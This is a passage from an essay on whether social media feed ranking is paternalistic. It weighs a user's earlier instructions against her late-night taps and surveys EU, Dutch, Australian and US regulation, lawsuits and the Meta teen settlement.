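One way to judge the charge is to consider people's desires about their own desires, an idea philosophers associate with Harry Frankfurt. Sunstein uses it to describe a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wishes he could quit. If a user is drawn to outrage clips but wishes she weren't, a platform that helps her resist them is acting on her wish rather than imposing its own view of what is good for her. It also doesn't have to guess what she would want if she were perfectly rational. But some users have no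 view about their own tastes, and others wish to lose a harmless taste because they are ashamed of it.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge welfare without deciding which self is the true one. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the worse one when the better one is available. If a user sometimes chooses one kind of post and sometimes another when both are available, this test ranks neither above the other.

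| When she chooses | Her order |
|---|---|
| Planning tomorrow's feed | Friends' news, explainers, outrage |
| While scrolling | Outrage, friends' news, explainers |

She prefers friends' news to explainers on both occasions, so the platform can safely rank friends' news higher. But it can't place outrage above or below either of them, which is the decision it needs to make. Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices that people make when they can't pay attention, process information or carry out their plans properly. If the platform discards the choices she makes while scrolling, it would rank outrage last. To justify this, it would have to show that scrolling impairs her choices, which is much of what the dispute was about.

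### Every ranking steers

Sunstein and Thaler also argue that paternalism is unavoidable. If customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at the front, the director can't give them what they would have chosen anyway, because their choice depends on where she puts the food. A feed also has to put something first, so a platform that ranks by clicks can't claim to be neutral. Ranking by engagement steers people towards posts that get a reaction, and a chronological feed steers them towards accounts that post often.

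But the fact that no ranking is neutral doesn't show which one is justified. A cafeteria must put some food at the front, but that doesn't mean it should be fruit. A platform that ranks by clicks to make money also steers its users, but this isn't paternalistic, because the platform isn't trying to do them good. Against Sunstein and Thaler, Infante and colleagues point out that the cafeteria director can't use customers' preferences to decide how to arrange the food if customers have no settled preferences before they see it.

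Engagement ranking may still be manipulative. Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) defines manipulation as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He objects that it fails to respect their autonomy and may lead them to choices that serve the manipulator's welfare rather than their own. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he says that people can be manipulated into using social media for hours.

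Sunstein doesn't object to recommendation algorithms in general. In the Harvard Gazette's *Lately, my algorithm is trash*, he says he would be grateful to hear about a new book on constitutional law. He is concerned about algorithms that exploit people's lack of information or their biases, such as a focus on the short term. By that standard, autoplay that keeps a user watching because she hasn't got round to stopping is more suspect than a good recommendation, even if each keeps her on the app for ten more minutes.

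The definition is hard to apply to feeds because many harmless pleasures, such as jokes, don't appeal to deliberation. Barnhill (2016) questions whether manipulation should be defined as failing to engage reflection. Asking users what they find manipulative may not help either. In experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum, people on the left mostly supported nudges when they were illustrated with liberal policies and opposed the same nudges when they were illustrated with conservative ones, while people on the right did the opposite.

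It is easier to check whether an influence still works when people know about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a nudge limits a person's autonomy if, once she knew about it, she would reject it and it would stop working. It describes an office where people paid more for coffee after someone hung a painting of eyes above the pot, although most hadn't noticed it or connected it with payment. By contrast, in a study of end-of-life care, telling people that a default had been chosen because defaults usually work didn't weaken its effect. A platform could test its feed by explaining the ranking to a random half of its users and seeing how many still want it.

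### Two feeds compared

A platform can judge how serious the charge of paternalism is by considering whether it asked the user, told her about the change, lets her reverse it, and gains from it. The table compares a feed that shows less outrage at the user's request with one that hides posts to lift people's mood.

| | Less outrage on request | Posts hidden to lift mood |
|---|---|---|
| Did the platform ask her? | Yes, or she raised it herself | No |
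| Did it tell her? | Yes | Often not, and she can't see what is missing |
| Can she reverse it? | Yes, if the setting is easy to find | Only if she knows about it |
| Does the platform gain? | It may lose clicks | It may, if happier users stay longer |

According to the Harvard Gazette, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 users without their knowledge in an experiment published in 2014. Judging by their behaviour, the change made some users slightly gloomier and others slightly less so. This was a study rather than a permanent ranking policy, and it wasn't designed to cheer everyone up, but users couldn't refuse the change because they didn't know about it.

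The charge of paternalism depends mainly on whether users agreed to the feed, not on whether it aims at reflection or mood, so the judgments on the two feeds in the table could also be reversed. A platform that treats one request for less outrage as permission to hide all political news, or makes the setting hard to undo, is open to the charge. If a platform offers a feed designed to improve mood, explains what it hides and lets users switch back, they can choose it as they would any other service.

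Telling users about a change afterwards and letting them reverse it only partly makes up for not asking first, because many users keep whatever default they get. If the platform gains from the change, that is a reason to ask for stronger evidence that users benefit, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing, since a better feed can also attract more visits. Engagement ranking raises the same concerns if the platform never asked users and earns money from the time they spend.

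A feed that passes the test may still be bad for people. A user can ask for less abuse in her feed, get it and end up lonelier, as some people did in the filtering experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. The platform should tell her about that risk, but giving her the filter isn't paternalistic if she still wants it.

### Children

Mill put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind for that person's own good. For children, he put it on those who oppose the interference. An eight-year-old's request for more violent videos doesn't settle whether a platform should show them, even if she promises she won't regret it.

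Restricting what children see won't necessarily help them. The experiments on leaving Facebook and Instagram included nobody under 18, so a platform can't assume that changes that benefit adults will also benefit children. A platform also isn't necessarily the right judge of what is good for a child. A parent who limits a child's chocolate knows the child and doesn't earn more when the child eats it, while a platform may earn more when the child keeps watching.

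Teenagers are a harder case than small children because many already have considered views about their feeds. Emily Weinstein, a Harvard researcher who interviews teenagers about technology, describes a 17-year-old who got posts about prom every time she refreshed her feed and wanted to see something else. Another teenager, a keen gamer, saw adverts for sports betting and online gambling in his feed. A platform can give the first teenager what she wants without being paternalistic. It should keep gambling adverts away from the gamer whether or not he objects to them.

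Weinstein wants young people to have more control over algorithms, but doesn't think they should be solely responsible for resisting designs that exploit their vulnerabilities. In the four-question test, a young child's agreement isn't enough, so the platform should also ask a parent or guardian. As children get older, their own answers should count for more. The question about what the platform gains matters more for children than for adults, because children are less able to recognise when someone is taking advantage of them.

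## Deciding who settles the conflict

On Sunday afternoon, a user asks an app to show her no short videos after 11 pm. At midnight on Wednesday, she opens the app's video tab and taps a short video. The platform has to respond within a second, though her tap conflicts with her earlier request.

When a user taps a video at midnight, the feed can play it, follow it with another, and use the tap to choose what she sees on later days. The tap is good evidence that she wants this video now, but much weaker evidence about whether she wants another or what she will want on later nights.

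### The user at midnight

If the user's choice in the moment takes priority, the video plays despite her rule. She knows things at midnight that she didn't know on Sunday, perhaps that she can't sleep or that a friend has just posted a clip of her new baby. The platform also doesn't have to judge which of her wishes is the real one. European law leans toward this approach. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a platform that offers several ways of ranking to let users change their choice "at any time".

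But she made the rule for the nights when she would be tempted to break it. If her first tap overrides it, it works only on nights when she doesn't need it. The European Commission makes a similar criticism of TikTok's screen-time tools in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). It provisionally concludes that the tools don't seem to help people control their use, because users can easily dismiss them.

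Some taps are hardly decisions. Hoang, a marketing researcher at the University of Leicester, and her colleagues interviewed 32 people who considered their own use excessive. One participant described opening TikTok at the slightest boredom and said their thumb went to its old spot by reflex. The interviews can't show how common such reflexes are, because the researchers chose people who already thought they had a problem. But when a tap is a reflex, a platform that questions it isn't overruling the user's judgement.

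### Her instruction from Sunday

If the app follows the earlier instruction, it won't play the video until morning. She gave that instruction when nothing was tempting her, and the *Digital Addiction* experiment found that many people will give up money to keep such limits. However, she didn't foresee the baby clip, and she asked for a feed without short videos, not for the app to lock her out.

An app can hold a user to her earlier choice for a while and still let her change her mind. With a one-session override, it plays the video but restores her rule the next night. It can also leave that night's viewing out of the data it learns from, so that one lapse doesn't fill the next day's feed. Another option is to make her wait ten minutes before the video plays. The app can also let her tighten the rule immediately but wait until the next day to apply any loosening, so that she can still abandon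 the rule, but not on impulse.

Suppose she taps on a short video on ten nights. She would regret seven of those sessions and has a good reason for the other three. A ten-minute wait outlasts five of the seven urges, but she also misses one of the sessions she had a good reason for, because she falls asleep. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the app does | Regretted sessions | Sessions with a good reason |
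|---|---|---|
| Plays the video at once | 7 | 3 |
| Makes her wait ten minutes | 2 | 2 |
| Refuses until morning | 0 | 0 |

If a good session helps her as much as a regretted one harms her, the wait and the refusal both leave her no better or worse off, while playing at once leaves her worse off by the equivalent of four regretted sessions. The wait is better than refusal if a good session helps her more than a regretted one harms her. Playing at once is best only if a good session helps her more than five times as much as a regretted one harms her. These comparisons leave out the annoyance of waiting. A platform can't measure these values, but it can let her choose the length of the wait on Sunday.

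*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools that already work along these lines. OneSec inserts a pause before a chosen app opens. MyTime lets people schedule limits on apps they consider a poor use of their time, and it cut use of those apps by 21% without changing use of the ones they valued. But both tools act on whole apps, so they can't let the baby clip through and hold back the rest. The best length for a wait is also unknown.

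The DSA requires that a user be able to change her choice at any time. It is unclear whether a delay on changing settings meets that requirement, even if she asked for the delay. A platform could avoid the problem by delaying the video instead and letting her change the setting at any time.

A user's choice of feed has to last beyond the session in which she makes it. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on a complaint by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, about how Facebook and Instagram treated people who chose a feed that wasn't based on profiling (the use of personal data to predict what someone will want). The apps went back to the profiled feed when users moved to another section or reopened the app. In a summary judgment, the court ordered Meta to keep the choice in place for Dutch users. Meta said it would appeal. The order protects a user's choice against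 the platform's default, but it doesn't cover the harder case in which she later goes against that choice herself.

### The platform and its default

Most users never give an instruction, so the platform's default decides for them. Only a fifth of the more than 6,000 people surveyed across six countries in 2025 said they would choose to turn off personalised recommendations, according to The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds*. Fewer would probably do so, since finding a setting takes effort. In the *Digital Addiction* sample, only 5% were already using an app to limit their phone time. About a quarter of participants in the 2023 X experiment were already using the chronological feed, but X offers that in a tab next to the main one.

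Low use of a setting doesn't show that people are content with the default. Most Facebook users changed which news outlets they followed when researchers showed them the buttons, and people in the Compass trial revised their preferences far more often when the extension prompted them. A platform can therefore lead the same users to make very different choices by moving a setting from a menu into a prompt.

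The case for leaving the midnight decision to the platform is that only the platform has the data to learn what works. It could try several night rules on random groups, ask people the next morning whether they were glad, and make the best one the default.

The platform also profits when users tap on posts. El Malki and colleagues collect figures on how much activity a platform can lose with a different default. In November 2021, the users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed long-term saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. When Meta tested partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. These falls don't show whether users were better or worse off, but they explain why a platform might hesitate to study that question.

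The European Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok settles conflicts like the midnight case in favour of behaviour. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express choice to see less of something. If so, a user who presses "not interested" and later watches a similar video to the end will get more of them. TikTok rejects the findings, and Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes its claim to give users "direct and intuitive control". A button can be easy to find and still have little effect, so the useful test is to have a random group of users press it and count how many similar videos they see over the following week.

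Even a platform that wants to honour the Sunday rule may lose her to another app at five past midnight. Meta's chief legal officer made a similar argument in August 2026 about limits for teenagers that the company had just accepted, saying that success depends on other platforms following Meta's lead (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). The argument suits Meta, but it is plausible. If the user watches the same kind of video elsewhere, the platform has lost a visit without helping her.

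### A chosen intermediary or a panel of users

If a user's ranking instructions were kept outside any one platform, they could apply across the apps she uses. She might choose a company, a charity or a piece of software on her phone to store and apply them. This intermediary wouldn't have to earn money from her clicks, and she could replace it if it served her badly.

Bluesky already lets outsiders build feeds for its users. With SkyFeed and Graze, people write their own rules about accounts and keywords, which takes some technical skill. El Malki and colleagues built Bonsai, which lets a user describe the feed she wants in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and a set of instructions for picking posts, and she can edit both. She also chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity should count.

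Fifteen Bluesky users tried building feeds with Bonsai over several weeks. They discovered new posts and filtered out irrelevant or toxic ones, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some found it a strain. People who volunteer to build a feed are probably more motivated than most, so the average user might well give up sooner.

An intermediary that controls only the order of her feed also can't stop her from opening the video tab. To do that, it would need the platform's cooperation or some control over her phone. If it makes money when people use its feed more, it will have the same reason as the platform to enforce the rule loosely.

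A panel of users, picked at random and given time to hear the arguments, could decide instead. It could decide whether autoplay should stop at 11 pm for everyone who hasn't chosen otherwise, though it wouldn't rule on one person's tap. It could also consider arrangements that help only if many people adopt them. The American students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok also wanted to be paid if they were the only ones leaving, so asking users as a group can produce a different answer from asking each of them separately.

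But that study was about leaving a platform, and there is little evidence on how well a panel would set the rules of a feed. If 60 of 100 members want a night limit, their preference gives the other 40 no reason to accept it for themselves. A panel is therefore better suited to choosing a default, which individuals can change, than a limit. The company could also pick the question or ignore the result, unless it had bound itself to follow the panel.

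### The European Union and Australia

A regulator can bind every large platform at once, so no platform loses users by being the only one to comply. But a regulator has to write one rule for millions of people, and it works slowly. The European Commission, for example, opened its investigation of Facebook and Instagram in May 2024 and reached its first findings on their design in July 2026.

The DSA doesn't specify what feeds should rank by. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what they recommend, and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require the same platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks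 to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The law therefore protects both users' choices and their wellbeing, but doesn't settle which takes priority when they conflict.

In 2026 the Commission used the articles on risk to criticise the design of feeds. In February it suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time and introduce effective breaks, including at night. In July it said that Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations depend less on engagement (Erkul Dayanç, 2026, *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*).

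The latest finding comes closest to choosing what feeds should rank by. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, from 6 November, concerns "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. The suggested remedies include relying more on what users explicitly ask for and no longer using viewing time as a signal. The Commission wants to protect wellbeing, but these remedies are closer to ranking by what users want on reflection. Relying on explicit requests would not protect someone with an eating disorder who sincerely asks for weight-loss videos.

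In the midnight case, these suggestions would still let the video play, but no other video would start automatically after it. Her viewing time wouldn't affect Thursday's feed, and a break might interrupt her if she kept watching.

None of these findings is final. TikTok called the February one "categorically false" and said it would challenge it by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If the Commission confirms a finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, wants the EU to go further and set binding design rules for all platforms. Clear rules would spare regulators from arguing each case anew, but they could also write today's guesses about design into law before anyone has tested them well.

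Australia's government proposed in 2026 to require platforms to let users opt out of algorithmic recommendations and see a feed of friends, family and pages they follow. Platforms would also have to protect under-18s from harmful content, including posts that encourage eating disorders. Adults could choose either feed, but those who did nothing would keep the personalised one. Lisa Harrison, a media lecturer at Flinders University quoted in The Straits Times, said that giving Australians the option did not mean they would use it.

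### American laws and trials

US states have concentrated on minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) bars platforms from showing under-18s an "addictive feed", roughly one ranked using data about the user, unless a parent consents. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules she proposed in September 2025. California passed a similar law, SB 976, in the same year as New York, and its central requirement is also parental consent (He, 2024, *California attorney general seeks to help parents shield kids from social media*). NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the California law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of the law stand for now, but blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes by default. The court did not rule out challenges by individual companies.

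These laws are meant to protect children's wellbeing, and they let parents decide. A 16-year-old who wants a personalised feed after thinking it over carefully can't have one if her parents refuse.

Courts have instead asked whether a feed's design harmed someone. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their products in ways that harmed a young woman's mental health. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube's owner, Google, owes $1.8 million, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*. Meta has appealed, as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports. The verdict doesn't tell either company how to rank posts, but it gives both a financial reason to change because thousands of similar claims are pending. Meta settled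 with both plaintiffs before a second Los Angeles trial in October, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

A trial against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and ended in a settlement after eight days. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey had accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay a large group of states up to about $17 billion over ten years and to change its apps for under-18s. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal.

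The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms. Teenagers get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 am, and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also offer them a feed that isn't personalised. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta*, it must prompt them with clear options to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed, but both stay on unless someone turns them off. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, notes that parents can make the alternative settings the default for their child.

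A settlement creates no legal precedent. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some critics think the terms would have failed constitutional review if a law or a court had imposed them. A New Mexico judge has nevertheless ordered Meta to limit minors to 90 hours a month, according to Stocktonia, a California news site, and Meta is challenging the judgments in that state. The limit averages three hours a day, which minors could use at any time, so it alone would not prevent late-night use.

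| Measure | Who decides | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | The user, at any time | Her choice, momentary or reflective |
| Amsterdam ruling, 2025 | The user, when she picked the feed | Reflective choice |
| Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta, 2026 | The regulator | Wellbeing, partly through reflective choice |
| New York and California laws | The parent | Minors' wellbeing |
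| Los Angeles verdict, 2026 | A jury, after the harm | Wellbeing |
| Meta settlement, 2026 | The states and Meta, then the parent | Minors' wellbeing |
| Australian proposal, 2026 | The user; for minors, also the state | Adults' choice and minors' wellbeing |

None of these measures requires a platform to obey an instruction as specific as "no short videos after 11 pm".

### Adults and minors

I think an adult's Sunday instruction should govern her feed, but she should be able to override it for one night after a wait that she chose herself. The platform should not treat the override as evidence of her tastes, and should ask her a few days later whether she still wants the rule. If she keeps overriding it and says each time that she was glad she had, the rule is probably out of date. A regulator is better placed to make sure that platforms offer and keep such a setting than to choose the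 bedtime.

The Meta settlement offers adults less than this. According to The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), adults can adopt some of the new controls one at a time, such as reminders about their daily time, but can't opt into the full set of teen restrictions. An adult who wants a midnight block that only someone else can lift can't get one from Meta, although teenagers get it automatically.

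If the user is 15, Facebook and Instagram will block her at midnight once Meta introduces the night block, which it must do within six months. The block will apply whatever she said on Sunday or wants on Wednesday. Between 11 pm and midnight, though, her own rule will have no more force than an adult's. If rival platforms accept equivalent terms, the block will run from 10 pm to 7 am and the daily allowance will drop to an hour per app, according to The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026). That would make her rule unnecessary on those apps, but it would also override the choice of a teenager who had sensibly decided that an hour after 10 pm suits her.

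Parents are a kind of intermediary the child didn't choose, and they have limited time. The Commission objects that TikTok's parental controls take time and skill to set up. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law also objects to the reliance on parents in Meta's settlement, in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The settlement deals with part of this problem by keeping the limit on if a parent does nothing.

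A default time limit helps only if the child can't dismiss it. Capital's *Comisia Europeană*, a Romanian report on the July finding against Meta, says the European Commission found even the limits switched on by default for teenagers easy to dismiss. Limiting hours also doesn't change how the feed is ranked. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified in Oakland, compares such a limit to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day. Jennifer King of Stanford University points out that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll. Instead, teenagers will get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

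To apply different rules to minors, a platform must know which users are minors. Meta's age checks may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, so up to a tenth of the older group could escape the night block. Stricter checks would catch more minors but would probably also lock out more adults by mistaking them for minors.

It is uncertain how much these limits will improve teenagers' wellbeing, because the experiments on leaving Facebook and Instagram covered only adults. An independent auditor will check whether the measures work, but its recommendations are mostly non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, also expects that the states will have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. If so, other platforms and regulators may learn little from the largest trial of such limits so far.

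The case for overruling minors is stronger where a mistake is hard to undo. A teenager who regrets a late night can go to bed earlier the next day, but she can't take back a video once strangers have copied it. In July 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok accounts for minors aren't safe enough, partly because minors can make them public. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that strangers can then see what they post, and that the "For You" feed can recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to anyone.

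### When other people bear the effects

Suppose the midnight video mocks a stranger by name. The user's instruction and her tap both concern how she spends her own evening, and the stranger agreed to neither. Even if she would, on reflection, endorse watching the video, that is no reason for the platform to spread it. Moving it down the feed to protect the stranger isn't paternalistic, because the platform is protecting someone other than the user.

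Her tap can also affect what other viewers see, since rankers learn from everyone's behaviour. If thousands of people break their own rules by tapping on the same clip at midnight, the platform may treat it as popular and show it to people who have set no rule. Leaving such taps out of the training data would protect those people as well as her.

A user should be able to relax a limit that protects only herself, but not one that protects somebody else. Courts and legislators can decide which posts are illegal. Lawful but hostile posts are harder to regulate, because a government that decides which political posts to move down could use that power against its critics. A panel drawn from different political groups would be less dangerous, and it could start with rules that require little sacrifice from users, like the tie-break against hostile posts in the simulated Twitter timelines. Design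 rules about autoplay or lasting settings are safer still, since they apply whatever a post says.

The user and her friends may each be awake on Wednesday because the others are online. They could agree to the same 11 pm rule. An earlier tool called NUGU reduced phone use by having groups set shared goals and hold each other to them. For teenagers, blocking every large app at the same hour could coordinate them without anyone having to organise it, and they wouldn't miss conversations because their friends would be offline too.
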